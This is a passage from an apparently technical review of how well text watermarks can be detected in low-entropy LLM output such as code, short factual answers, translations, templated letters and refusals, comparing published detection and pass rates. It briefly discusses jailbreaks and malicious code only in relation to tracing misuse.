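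| Benchmark | Pass rate without watermark | Green list: pass rate | Green list: detection rate | SWEET: pass rate | SWEET: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40% | 32.6% | 84% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 18% | 33.8% | 59% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15% | 23.7% | 38% |

The plain green list can do better if the operator accepts more broken programs. Lee and colleagues also compared settings at which a random watermarked program outscores a random human-written one at least 90% of the time. At those settings, the plain green list lost 24% of its working programs on HumanEval, 36% on MBPP and 67% on DS-1000, while SWEET lost 2%, 12% and 28%. The plain green list flagged 72% of the MBPP programs and SWEET flagged 55%, so SWEET's advantage on MBPP was that more of its programs still worked. Lee and colleagues chose the settings using results on the test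 problems themselves, so an operator who has to fix them in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

The distortion-free watermark from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* did very little damage to code but was rarely detected. The HumanEval pass rate with the watermark was 33.6%, and the detector flagged only 8.5% of the watermarked programs, not much above the false positive rate. Raising the temperature to 1.0 added entropy, which lifted detection to 43%, but the pass rate fell to 19.3%. Unwatermarked programs written at that temperature passed only 18.3% of the time, so the drop came from the temperature rather than the watermark.

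As Lee and colleagues raised the entropy cut-off, names, such as those of variables, grew from 26% to 63% of the watermarked tokens, and indentation almost disappeared. Keywords such as "if" and "for" grew from 12% to 20%, presumably because a programmer can often arrange the same logic in several ways. A watermark that is largely in variable names is easy to weaken by renaming the variables.

### Better tests for the same text

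Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, leave generation alone and change only the detector. Their method, EWD, gives each token a weight w equal to its spike entropy minus the lowest possible value, so a fully forced token counts for nothing. With g = 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, the score is

z = Σ w(g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ w²).

The weights differ between fairly free and very free tokens, whereas SWEET treats all tokens above its cut-off alike. Weighting also removes the need to choose a cut-off from samples of code.

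Lu and colleagues ran three detectors on the same set of programs, which StarCoder had generated with a green-list watermark, at a false positive rate of 1%. On MBPP, the plain detector flagged 12%, SWEET's detector 41% and EWD 57%. On HumanEval, the rates were 33%, 46% and 47%, so EWD barely improved on SWEET. In the same study, the plain detector flagged 98.5% of watermarked news text. The news samples were about 200 tokens long and came from a different model, OPT-1.3B, so entropy accounts for only part of the gap between code and news.

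Their calculation for a 200-token low-entropy text separates the effect of entropy from that of length. The text's average spike entropy is 0.608, compared with 0.807 for news and a minimum of 0.57, and only 24 of its tokens exceed SWEET's cut-off. At a threshold of z = 2, which flags 2.3% of unwatermarked texts, the plain detector misses 84% of watermarked texts, SWEET's detector misses 42% and EWD misses 33%. At the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for prose, the same numbers imply that SWEET's detector and EWD would each catch only about 2%. These detection estimates are pessimistic because they use the minimum green share from the spike-entropy theorem.

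Entropy weights also discard some good evidence. At the Berlin step the weight is tiny whichever token appears. But if "Munich" is green and the model writes it despite its original probability of 1%, the boost is a likely cause. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes’ Rule Derived Detector*, therefore score each token by the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the watermarked model would write it, divided by the probability that the unwatermarked model would. If G is the total probability of the green tokens before the boost, and R that of the red ones, the score is

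δ − ln(e^δ G + R) for a green token, and −ln(e^δ G + R) for a red one.

With δ = 2, "Munich" green and "Berlin" red, "Munich" scores 1.94 and "Berlin" scores −0.06. With the colours swapped, "Munich" scores −1.99 and "Berlin" scores 0.01. The expected token, "Berlin", barely changes the total under either colouring, while the unexpected "Munich" changes it by nearly 2.

Huang and colleagues prove that no other test detects more watermarked text at the same false positive rate. The proof assumes that the detector knows the prompt and that unwatermarked text follows the model's probabilities. Human programmers do not write exactly as the model does, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation somewhat reduces accuracy.

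Huang and colleagues tested three detectors on green-list programs with StarCoder2-7B. At a false positive rate of 1%, the plain detector flagged 11% of the programs on HumanEval, EWD flagged 45% and the Bayes-rule detector flagged 64%. On MBPP, the figures were 8%, 35% and 44%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the Bayes-rule detector flagged 83% on HumanEval and 91% on MBPP. Huang and colleagues don't report pass rates. The choice of detector doesn't affect how many programs work, because all three detectors were run on the same programs.

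The studies' detection rates pool working and broken programs. Detection could be lower among the working ones, which are the only ones worth misusing, because the Bayes-rule detector gets its strongest evidence from places where the boost overrode a nearly certain token, and these overrides are also the most likely to break a program.

### What the detector has to know

SWEET, EWD and the Bayes-rule detector have to run a language model over the suspect program, ideally the original model with the original prompt. In a cheating case, the teacher has the assignment text, which is probably close to the prompt, but someone who finds an unexplained script on a server has only the script and no prompt to go with it.

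Researchers simulate the second situation by giving the detector a generic prompt, such as the header of an empty function called "solution". Lu and colleagues' accuracy scores imply that EWD's detection rate on MBPP fell from 74% to about 45%, at a false positive rate of 5%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Bayes-rule detector's rate fell from 64% to 30% on HumanEval and from 44% to 29% on MBPP. The plain green-list detector never uses the prompt, so its detection rate does not change, but that rate was already low. A provider that still has the prompt in its logs probably has the reply too, and so does not need the watermark.

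The need for the original model is easier to remove. Gu and colleagues point out that giving outside verifiers a company's model risks leaking it, and that running a large model on every suspect file takes a lot of computation. Invisible Entropy replaces the original model with a predictor of 130 million parameters, under 1% of StarCoder's size. A small text-reading model turns the preceding tokens into a list of numbers, and a simple network uses these to predict whether the next token's entropy is below the cut-off. Predicting the exact entropy proved too difficult, but a scheme like SWEET needs only a yes-or-no answer. The generator and detector use the same predictor, so they agree on which tokens to mark and count even where the prediction is wrong.

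At a false positive rate below 5%, Invisible Entropy flagged 79% of StarCoder's HumanEval programs, with a pass rate of 29.4%. SWEET with the full model also flagged 79%, with a pass rate of 30.1%, but it flagged 62% when its detector used a one-billion-parameter relative of StarCoder. On MBPP, Invisible Entropy flagged 53% of programs, with a pass rate of 30.1%, while the plain green list flagged 72%, with a pass rate of only 24.2%. Gu and colleagues trained their predictor on MBPP problems, so HumanEval is the fairer test.

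Invisible Entropy also adjusts its cut-off for each text, lowering it in steps while tracking the share of marked tokens and the number of green ones. Gu and colleagues argue that this cannot affect false positives, because their rate is the same at every cut-off. That holds for a cut-off fixed in advance, but choosing one based on the green count gives several chances of a high score, so the calculated rate no longer applies. Their published false positive limit is safer because it comes from human-written programs.

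### Splitting the likely tokens evenly

Gu, Du and Grundy (2026), in *SSG*, try to strengthen the signal that all of these detectors rely on. The ordinary green-list scheme colours tokens at random, so the two most likely tokens have the same colour half the time. If those two also hold nearly all the probability, boosting the green tokens shifts almost none of it. SSG (short for "sort-then-split by groups") ranks the tokens by probability, pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and uses the key to make one token in each pair green and the other red.

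With δ = 2, this raises the average share of green tokens from 77% to 87% at the weather step, but only from 51.7% to 53.4% at the Berlin step. The Berlin increase doubles the excess over chance, which would cut the text length needed from 13,800 tokens to about 3,450, still a long program. Gu, Du and Grundy likewise note that no split can help much when the model is almost certain of one token.

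Their tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3-8B, again with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate for Qwen rose as follows.

| Detector | HumanEval, random split | HumanEval, balanced split | MBPP, random split | MBPP, balanced split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 22% | 39% | 38% | 59% |
| SWEET | 29% | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| EWD | 33% | 51% | 57% | 74% |

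The balanced split changed pass rates by a few points in both directions, with no clear overall drop. Watermarking itself did lower them, with Qwen solving 31.8% of HumanEval problems without a watermark and between 25.6% and 29.9% with one. Pairing only the two most likely tokens gave most of the benefit, so the method does not need to sort the whole vocabulary at every step.

The drawback of the balanced split is that the detector cannot compute the colours from the text and the key alone. It has to reconstruct the ranking of the likely tokens, which depends on the prompt. When a generic prompt replaced the original, the balanced split improved detection in some cases and worsened it in others. For Qwen on HumanEval, it lowered EWD's detection rate from 43% to 28%. Across both models and benchmarks, detection rates with the balanced split and no original prompt ranged from 7% to 95%. Some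 of that spread is probably noise. With the random split, EWD flagged more of Qwen's HumanEval programs without the prompt (43%) than with it (33%), although losing information should not improve detection.

### Longer programs and code with comments

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer programs, since a function of 59 tokens gives any detector little evidence. On HumanEval and MBPP, SWEET separated watermarked from human-written code perfectly once the samples passed about 70 tokens. Lee and colleagues also tried ClassEval, a set of 100 problems that ask for a whole Python class, with human solutions averaging 352 tokens. SWEET detected 92% of the watermarked programs and the plain green list 84%, at a false positive rate below 5%. The number of problems solved in at least one of five attempts fell from 14 to 13 with SWEET and to 12 with the plain scheme. So few problems were solved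 that these differences are weak evidence of whether watermarking harms the code.

For the ClassEval test, Lee and colleagues used a version of StarCoder trained to follow instructions. Its next-token distributions had much lower entropy than the original's, so they had to search for cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.2, instead of 0.3 to 1.2, and tried boosts as high as δ = 20. Results in other programming languages were mixed. In C++, where solutions averaged 100 tokens, SWEET flagged 82% and the plain scheme 60%. In Java, at a similar length, SWEET flagged 46% and the plain scheme 52%, though more of SWEET's programs worked.

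Coding assistants often mix code with comments and explanations. A single entropy cut-off works poorly on such text, because a cut-off that protects the code leaves too little of the prose watermarked. *CATMARK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups generation steps with similar next-token distributions as the text is being written. Each group gets its own cut-off, calculated from the entropies seen in that group so far. The detector cannot recover the groups, so it uses one cut-off for the whole text and weights the tokens above it by entropy.

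Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to solve each problem and comment every line. In their timing tests on HumanEval, the outputs were over 550 tokens long. At a false positive rate below 5%, CATMARK flagged 83% of the HumanEval outputs with a pass rate of 82.3%. EWD flagged 82%, but its pass rate was 74.6%. SWEET matched CATMARK's pass rate only with a high cut-off, at which it flagged 44%. Zhang and colleagues list no pass rate for unwatermarked code in their main results, so readers can compare the harm done by different schemes but can't tell how much CATMARK itself does.

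The plain green-list detector flagged only 21% of the same outputs, even though they contained prose and were about nine times as long as the programs in Lee and colleagues' test. That rate corresponds to an average z-score of about 0.85. In the simplified case used earlier for mixtures of free and forced tokens, a 550-token text would get that score if about 7% of its tokens were free. On programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, where answers contain more explanation, the plain detector flagged 85% of the outputs and CATMARK flagged all of them.

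*Signature filtering* (Hong, Chen and Yu, 2026) adds a second stage to an existing detector. If a text fails the normal test, the software deletes certain tokens or short token sequences and tests the rest, provided at least 30 tokens remain. An optimisation program chooses the deletions in advance by searching about 1,000 training texts for sequences whose removal would push the most watermarked texts over the threshold. The operator has to compute a new list of deletions whenever the key changes.

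Hong and colleagues report that filtering raised detection rates from 8–31% to 78–99%. These ranges cover both code and weakly marked prose, across six models and several watermarks. For code, they gave each model the first 30 tokens of an existing text and had it continue for 200 more, instead of having it solve problems, so these results are not directly comparable with the others.

The gain may also bring more false alarms. If the hash uses only the previous token, the key fixes the colour of every pair of neighbouring tokens. A learned list that deletes red pairs will delete the same pairs from human-written code, raising the share of green tokens there too. In an example from the paper, filtering raised the score of a watermarked passage from 1.63 to 6.67 and that of an unwatermarked one from −0.14 to 1.66. Hong and colleagues find that, in the worst case, a number of deletions proportional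 to the square root of the text's length can flip a correct decision. They describe the false positives in their experiments as controllable and often negligible.

### The results compared

The table gives HumanEval results where a study reports them. The figure in brackets is the same study's detection rate for the plain green-list watermark.

| Scheme | Model | Text length in tokens | Detection rate | False positive rate | Pass rate |
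|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | StarCoder, 15.5B | 59 on average | 84% (40%) | under 5% | 33.4% before, 32.6% after |
| EWD | StarCoder, 15.5B | 15 or more | 69% (41%) | 5% | 31.0% after |
| Invisible Entropy | StarCoder, 15.5B | single functions | 79% (65%) | under 5% | 33.4% before, 29.4% after |
| Bayes-rule detector | StarCoder2, 7B | over 15 | 83% (29%) | 5% | not reported |
| CATMARK | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | over 550, with comments | 83% (21%) | under 5% | 82.3% after |
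| SSG with EWD | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 16 to 512 | 71% (36%) | 5% | 31.8% before, 27.8% after |
| Signature filtering (prose and code) | six models, 1.3B to 14B | 200 | 78–99% (8–31%) | about 3 in 100,000 before filtering | unaffected by the filter |

The rows do not show which scheme is best, because results for the plain green list alone range from 21% to 65% on the same 164 problems, depending on the model, the temperature and the strength of the boost. In every study, the researchers also set up the rival methods that they compared with their own. Comparisons within each row are more reliable. Taking account of the model's probabilities improved detection substantially in all of these experiments, usually without breaking more programs.

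### False alarms and newer models

A false positive rate of 1% or 5% is very high for a detector that scans code in bulk. In a million human-written files, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms, whereas the z-score threshold of 4 should produce about 30. The benchmarks are too small to measure a rate anywhere near that low, since 1% of HumanEval's human solutions is one or two programs. An operator can calculate a stricter threshold, but the detection rate at that threshold would be well below most of the figures in the table.

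The human-written solutions may not represent all unwatermarked code either. Gu, Du and Grundy report that, at thresholds meant to flag 1% of unwatermarked code, the detector flagged 8.5% of Llama-3-8B's unwatermarked programs on HumanEval and 13.6% on MBPP. For Qwen, the rates were 0.6% and 1.9%. One possible cause is that a model repeats the same idioms across programs, so its programs will all score high if those idioms happen to be green under the key. The calculated false positive rate doesn't rule this out because it is an average over keys. In practice, a provider's detector could attribute another company's code to the provider's own model.

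The models are also small and old by current standards. StarCoder and Llama 2 date from 2023, and StarCoder solved only a third of the HumanEval problems. Models that code better may leave less room for a watermark, and Huang and colleagues' results give some evidence for this. At a false positive rate of 1%, the plain detector flagged 59% of HumanEval programs by Llama-2-7B, a general-purpose model, but only 11% of those by StarCoder2-7B, a code model. The results for the instruction-trained StarCoder and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model are consistent with this.

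Longer programs could make up for this, since many exceed the roughly 640 tokens that an ideal detector needs when a tenth of them are free. But these experiments provide little evidence about programs of thousands of tokens, and none used a model close to the current frontier.

### Malicious code

None of these studies watermarks malicious code. Lee and colleagues cite malware as one reason for watermarking, pointing to reports that criminals were sharing machine-generated malware soon after ChatGPT appeared. The programs they test are programming exercises, such as a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a limit.

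A watermark could be easier or harder to detect in malware than in these exercises. A complete program is usually much longer than 59 tokens and lets the model choose many names and messages. But some parts, such as calls to the operating system or a known sequence of attack bytes, allow hardly any variation. The user can also ask for compact code without comments, which removes the prose that made mixed output easier to mark. Many malicious programs are compiled before they reach their targets, which discards the comments and usually the variable names.

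An investigator would rarely have the prompt, especially if it was a long jailbreak written to get round the model's training. The tests with generic prompts are therefore the closest match, although a generic request for a Python function resembles a benchmark prompt much more than it resembles a jailbreak. Even with this closer guess at the prompt, the Bayes-rule detector missed about 70% of StarCoder2's programs at a false positive rate of 1%.

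## Experiments on factual, formulaic and copied text

A fact, a fixed format or a source document can restrict a model's word choice as tightly as the syntax of a programming language. Such text is often also short, which makes a watermark even harder to detect. An investigator can sometimes pool many short messages from a suspected sender, but pooling helps little if nearly every token was forced.

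### Short factual answers

*WaterBench* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of watermarks across tasks. They ran Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model of that year, on nine tasks, ranging from naming a person's nationality to explaining a topic at length. They tuned each watermark twice, so that the detector flagged about 70% of outputs across the whole benchmark in one setting and about 95% in the other. The table gives detection rates for both versions of the green list and for a scheme that preserves the model's probabilities on average.

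| Kind of answer | Length of reference answer in tokens | Green list, 70% version | Green list, 95% version | Probability-preserving scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fact | 2–3 | 0% | 90% | 3% |
| Short answer from long documents, or code completion | 3–9 | 41% | 80% | 23% |
| Summary | 77–261 | 92% | 100% | 86% |
| Reply to an open-ended instruction | 64 | 95% | 99% | 88% |
| Long explanation | 237–251 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

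The 0% follows from arithmetic alone. The 70% version makes three quarters of the vocabulary green, so a green token is weak evidence. Even if all T tokens are green, the z-score is √(T/3), which reaches the threshold of 4 at 48 tokens. The test therefore cannot detect the watermark in a two-token answer, whatever its entropy. The 41% in the second row must come from outputs of about 50 tokens or more, so the model often wrote far more than the reference answer.

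The 95% version makes only a tenth of the vocabulary green. Two green tokens then give a z-score of 4.2, which is above the threshold of 4, so the detector can flag a two-token answer. But a two-token answer from a human has a 1% chance of being all green. The usual false positive rate for this threshold, 3 in 100,000, comes from the normal distribution, which fits long texts well but not very short ones. In the tests, the detector flagged about 1% of the human answers to the short factual questions.

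The stronger watermark also made the model's output much worse. Its boost of δ = 10 multiplies a green token's weight by about 22,000. If "Munich" were green and "Berlin" red, the model would name Munich as the capital of Germany more than 99% of the time. On the short factual questions, a score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 17.8 to 7.7 out of 100. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model 55% of the time without the watermark and less than 1% of the time with it.

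Some of the watermark evidence came from padding around the answer. One prompt asked whether the statement "Mountains are sites" was true or false and told the model to give only the answer. The unwatermarked model wrote "True", while the model with the 95% green list wrote "Sure thing! here is answer according to information at True". The extra words gave the detector more tokens to count, but a user would delete them.

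Tu and colleagues also noticed that strong watermarks could make the model answer questions it would otherwise decline. When asked for the nationality of Tadashi Kato, the unwatermarked model replied that it had no access to such information. With one of the strong watermarks, it answered Hawaii, but the correct answer was Japan.

The probability-preserving scheme, by contrast, barely changed the overall quality score (29.1, compared with 28.3 without a watermark) but caught only 3% of the short facts. A green-list variant that uses the same list at every position came closest to balancing detection and quality on short facts, flagging 96% of them and losing about a quarter of the quality score. On every other kind of task, it lost at least 60% of the score.

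### Single-letter answers and short summaries

Multiple-choice questions leave even less room for a watermark. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection*, tested several watermarks on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. SynthID-Text left accuracy unchanged at 46.7% for Llama-2 and 58.9% for Mistral, another small open model. They attribute this to the very short outputs, which are almost always the same, so the tournament has nothing to choose between. The plain green list can override the model, and it lowered accuracy to 44.5% for Llama-2 and 58.6% for Mistral.

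Dang and colleagues did not measure detection on these answers, but it is fairly safe to infer that SynthID-Text had almost nothing to mark, because a letter that the key did not change carries no evidence about the key. Detection would hardly improve if the model were less certain. With four possible replies, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can recognise at most 4% of single answers, by the same counting argument that limits any watermark on a small set of replies.

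Dang and colleagues' results on short summaries, which averaged 60 words, are harder to interpret. With the green list, the reported detection rates were 21.5% for Llama-2 and 26.6% for Mistral. With SynthID-Text, they were 18.7% and 6.4%. The researchers give no false positive rate for these figures. Their SynthID-Text detector also did little better than chance on 200-token prose, whereas Sander and colleagues detected 89% of answers of that length at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The low rates on summaries may therefore reflect the set-up as much as the length of the text.

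Dang and colleagues' scheme, SafeSeal, flagged 98.4% of the Llama-2 summaries. It edits the text after the model has finished, keeping names and times but replacing many of the other nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms chosen by a keyed tournament. This creates choices that the model did not have. But a near-synonym can change a fact. In one example, students who "are suing the college" became students who "are contacting the institution". The detector is a trained classifier, so its error rate has to be measured by testing. It wrongly flagged about 7% of unwatermarked texts from Mistral.

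Factual-looking text can also have high entropy. Dang and colleagues had Llama-2 continue a financial news story, and its figure for annual US economic growth was 2.5% without a watermark and 1.9% with SynthID-Text. They count such changes as damage from the watermark. But the prompt did not contain the figure, so the model was probably guessing, and a second run without a watermark could also have produced a different number. An invented statistic can carry the watermark signal because many different numbers would fit, whereas a well-known statistic leaves the model little choice. A detector should therefore do better on fabricated figures than on accurate ones, although none of these experiments tests that.

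### Translations and summaries

A translator has to keep the meaning of the source but can usually express it in several ways. In *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) call this constrained generation. They argue that entropy per token can be low in such tasks even when many different complete outputs are possible.

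Suppose a German sentence has eight equally good English translations, which differ at three places with two options each. Choosing among them takes 3 bits, so if each translation is 24 tokens long, the average is 0.125 bits per token, not much above the Berlin step. Ten such sentences contain 240 tokens, of which 30 are free to vary. A free token with two equally likely options is green at most 75% of the time, because both options are red in a quarter of cases. The plain green-list detector would then reach an average z-score of about 1.0, or 2.7 if it could count only the free tokens.

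A sequence-level watermark labels whole sentences green or red instead. The software generates drafts of each sentence until one is green. If half of all sentences are green, the chance that all eight translations are red is 1 in 256, so nearly every sentence in the output will be green. If all ten sentences in a text are green, the z-score is 3.2.

The advantage in the example comes from dropping the noise of the forced tokens and from making the sentence green almost every time. Le and colleagues instead attribute it to entropy that token-level methods miss because they work from one opening and leave out the other paths the sentence could have taken. For any single output, the token entropies can add up to less than the entropy of the whole distribution. But by the chain rule for entropy, the two are equal when averaged over the outputs the model would write, so the sentence has no extra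 entropy on average.

Earlier sequence-level schemes had trouble with translation for a different reason. SemStamp, for instance, converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors close together. Random planes divide the vector space into regions, and the key determines which regions are green and which are red. Good translations of a sentence have nearly the same meaning, so they tend to fall in the same region and are either all green or all red. Le and colleagues call this region collapse.

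Their own scheme, SeqMark, spreads the candidates out before colouring them. It works as follows for each sentence:

1. The model writes 50 drafts, and the software averages their vectors.
2. The key and the previous sentence determine which regions are green.
3. The model writes further candidates, and the software subtracts the average from each candidate's vector.
4. The software keeps the first candidate that falls in a green region, or gives up after a set number of attempts.

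Subtracting the average removes the meaning the drafts share and leaves their differences. In translation, the average similarity between two candidates was 0.97 under SemStamp and 0.01 under SeqMark, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. With three random planes, two candidates with a similarity of 0.97 would fall in the same region 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a similarity of 0.01.

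The table compares detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. In the first two columns, each sample pools 30 outputs, because one sentence provides too little evidence for a sequence-level test. SWEET, the scheme from the coding experiments, marks only uncertain tokens.

| Scheme | 30 translated sentences | 30 summaries | One translated passage of 8–10 sentences | One news continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
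| Plain green list | 25% | 26% | 11% | 92% |
| SWEET | 20% | 3% | 10% | 93% |
| SemStamp | 63% | 76% | 30% | 91% |
| SeqMark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Llama-2-7B-chat generated both the summaries and the news continuations, so a change of model does not explain the gap between 26% and 92% for the green list. The settings may have differed, because Le and colleagues searched for promising settings for each method. They used other models for the translations. Still, the low rates on 30 pooled outputs suggest that length is not the main obstacle for the green list here.

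SeqMark reached 100% detection without making the translations worse. On the longer passages, its translations had an automatic quality score of 87.7, compared with 87.1 without a watermark. A token-level method that forces a minimum number of green words into a translation achieved nearly perfect detection, but its quality score was about 6 points lower and readers could spot the odd word choices.

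The 1% false positive rate is lenient, and a stricter one requires more sentences. If half of all sentences are green, a text needs 15 sentences, all green, to reduce the chance of a false alarm to 3 in 100,000. A single sentence is nearly useless for detection. On individual translated sentences, SeqMark found 77% of the watermarked ones, and 77% of the sentences it flagged were watermarked. If the test contained equal numbers of watermarked and human sentences, the detector wrongly flagged about 23% of the human ones.

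SeqMark's detector also needs the language model and has to reproduce the same 50 drafts, which requires the source text. Le and colleagues trained a small network to predict the average vector from the prompt, so the detector no longer needs the model but still needs the prompt. In a smaller test on single sentences, this change reduced the share of watermarked sentences detected from 85% to 75%. Someone who finds a translated propaganda post might locate the original article, but would still have to guess the instructions given to the model.

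### Copied, proofread and templated text

When a model translates a text, it chooses most of the words but not the content. Other common tasks leave it fewer choices. The evidence on detecting watermarks in those tasks is mostly inferred from theory, with one measured example.

When a model copies a passage, the original author chose all the words. The interview that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' model reproduced almost word for word scored −1.1, far below the detection threshold, and other close copies should score similarly. A copy also keeps any watermark that was already in the source. If one company's model writes a watermarked passage and another company's model repeats it exactly, the first company's detector will still flag the text and the second company's will not. This correctly identifies which model composed the words, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which service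 the user last used.

In proofreading, the user chose most of the words, and many of the model's corrections are forced, since a misspelling like "recieve" has only one correct spelling. If a model changes 5% of the tokens in a 600-token essay, the average z-score is only 0.6, even if every change is a free choice with a 75% chance of being green. Scoring only the 30 changed tokens, if the detector could identify them, would raise the average to 2.7. The average score for the whole essay reaches 4 when the model has freely chosen about a third of the tokens, which is closer to rewriting than proofreading.

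In a templated letter, whoever wrote the form chose the standard wording, the user supplies the names and dates, and the model may write a few sentences in between. A 300-token letter with 50 free tokens would have an average z-score of 1.4. Pooling letters from the same template should work well if the detector counts each repeated sequence only once. Ten letters would then contain 250 tokens of standard wording and 500 free tokens, which gives an average z-score of 9.1. If the detector counted every repeat, the standard wording could cause false alarms even on letters that people filled in by hand.

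Pooling also requires the investigator to know that the letters belong together. This is realistic for a phishing campaign that reuses one message, but less so for a single fraudulent invoice.

### The same task on different models

A watermark's detection rate can also vary between models on the same task. In *WaterMax*, Giboulot and Furon (2024) had three chat models write 296 texts each: invented news articles, reports on well-known books, and stories. The texts were at most 256 tokens long, and the false positive rate was 1 in a million. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the green list and the Gumbel scheme detected very few of the watermarked texts, even with a strong green-list boost. Both did well on Phi-3-mini, and their results on Llama-3-8b-Instruct fell in between.

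The order matched the models' entropy. Giboulot and Furon measured each model's next-token distributions at a temperature of 1. Phi-3-mini had the highest average entropy, and Llama-2-7b-chat had the lowest, with many more nearly certain tokens. The newer Llama model therefore had more entropy available for a watermark than the older one, which shows that entropy does not always fall with each generation.

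Instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, may explain part of the difference. This comparison cannot isolate its effect because all three models had gone through such training, and they also differ in size and training data. A better test would run the same model on the same prompts before and after instruction training. Lee and colleagues came closer to this with StarCoder, whose instruction-trained version had much lower entropy than the original, but they used the two versions on different problems.

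Temperature had a large effect too. With Llama-3-8b-Instruct, the Gumbel scheme had a high detection rate only at high temperatures, which Giboulot and Furon note are seldom used in practice. A formula from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, makes it possible to calculate the effect for SynthID-Text. For the first layer of the tournament, the expected share of tokens with the value 1 is

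g = 3/4 − (1/4) Σ p²,

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A completely forced token gives 1/2, the same as chance, and a choice among very many equally likely tokens gives almost 3/4.

For the weather prompt, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the formula's result from 66% to 62%. The signal, which is the excess over 50%, shrinks by about a quarter, so the detector needs nearly twice as much text. For the Berlin prompt, the same change reduces the excess from half a percentage point to about 0.005 points, and the length needed grows more than 9,000-fold. Lowering the temperature thus somewhat weakens the signal from free tokens and nearly eliminates the already small signal from nearly forced ones.

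Nucleus sampling, or top-p, is a common setting with a similar effect. It keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches a set level, and discards the rest. Giboulot and Furon set this level to 0.95. At the Berlin step, "Berlin" alone exceeds that level, so the software discards "Munich" and a sampling-based watermark has only one token to choose from.

The formula also explains why Chen and colleagues could improve SynthID-Text by weakening each layer of its tournament. They mixed each layer's output with 20% of its input distribution, which preserves the model's probabilities on average and leaves more entropy for later layers. For other distortion-free schemes, which have no such simple formula, they report a strong positive correlation between entropy and the share of green tokens.

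They tested continuations of web text written by two small instruction-trained models. The table shows detection rates at 150 tokens for SynthID-Text and DiPmark, another distortion-free scheme, which they ran with five layers.

| Scheme | False positive rate | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 73% |
| SynthID-Text | 1 in 100,000 | 62% | 46% |
| DiPmark | 1 in 1,000 | 53% | 23% |
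| DiPmark | 1 in 100,000 | 35% | 6% |

SynthID-Text seems to work about equally well on both models at the lenient threshold, but its detection rates differ by 16 percentage points at the strict one. The weaker layers raised the strict rates to 67% and 49%, so changing the model had a larger effect than improving the design. At 250 tokens, the strict rates for the original SynthID-Text were 84% and 75%. Chen and colleagues do not vary the temperature in this comparison.

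WaterMax, the scheme that Giboulot and Furon propose, depends much less on the model and the temperature. Like SeqMark, it chooses among longer pieces of text. The model writes several drafts normally, and the software keeps the one with the highest watermark score. With n independent drafts of a complete text and a false positive rate of α, the detection rate is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

At α = 1 in a million, even 50 drafts would give a detection rate of only 0.005%, and reaching 96% would take over three million drafts. Dividing the text into chunks and choosing the best draft for each makes the method practical. In theory, nine chunks with 15 drafts each are enough for 96%, because the small advantage from each chunk adds up.

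WaterMax, using 16 chunks with ten drafts each, detected nearly all the texts from all three models at every temperature tested. Generating the texts took about 30 minutes, compared with 6 for the other schemes. However, the formula assumes that the drafts differ. Giboulot and Furon note that many drafts answering the prompt "Who are you?" will begin "I am", and they reduce the problem by forcing the first few tokens of each draft to differ. That works for stories and news articles, but ten drafts of a one-word factual answer will usually be the same word, and forcing them to differ would make most of them wrong.

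*WaterBench* and *WaterMax* report apparently opposite results for Llama-2-7B-chat. Tu and colleagues detected all of its long explanations with a probability-preserving watermark, while Giboulot and Furon detected very few of its articles and stories with the Gumbel scheme. Besides using different tasks and schemes, the first study had a false positive rate of up to 1 in 2,000, or 500 times as high as in the second, and its detector used a likelihood ratio, which draws on the model's own probabilities. Neither result is a general detection rate for Llama-2, because the rate depends on the model, task, settings, threshold and information available to the detector. A provider that replaces its model therefore has to measure the rate again for each kind of output, even if the watermark and key stay the same.

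## Experiments on refusals and jailbroken outputs

Almost no one has measured how well watermarks can be detected in refusals or jailbroken answers. Detection could fail because the software never applies the watermark, or because the text has too little entropy to carry it. Watermarking could also change how often a model refuses, and therefore how much harmful text there is to trace.

### Whether the software applies the watermark

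The sampling rules described so far use only the key, the preceding tokens and the model's probabilities, so the software marks a harmful answer by the same rule as a refusal. A prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request therefore does not by itself switch the watermark off.

Some refusals never pass through the sampler. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned an error. The model doesn't choose the words in such a message, so they can't carry a watermark. People who run an open model on their own computers can also use sampling software that adds no watermark, whether or not their requests are harmful.

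### How refusals begin

A refusal can be as short as about seven tokens, as in "I can't help with that." If half the vocabulary is green, the z-score is only 2.6 even when all seven tokens are green, which is below the threshold of 4. A SynthID-Text detector without the prompt also cannot score the first four tokens of a reply, because their seeds depend on the prompt.

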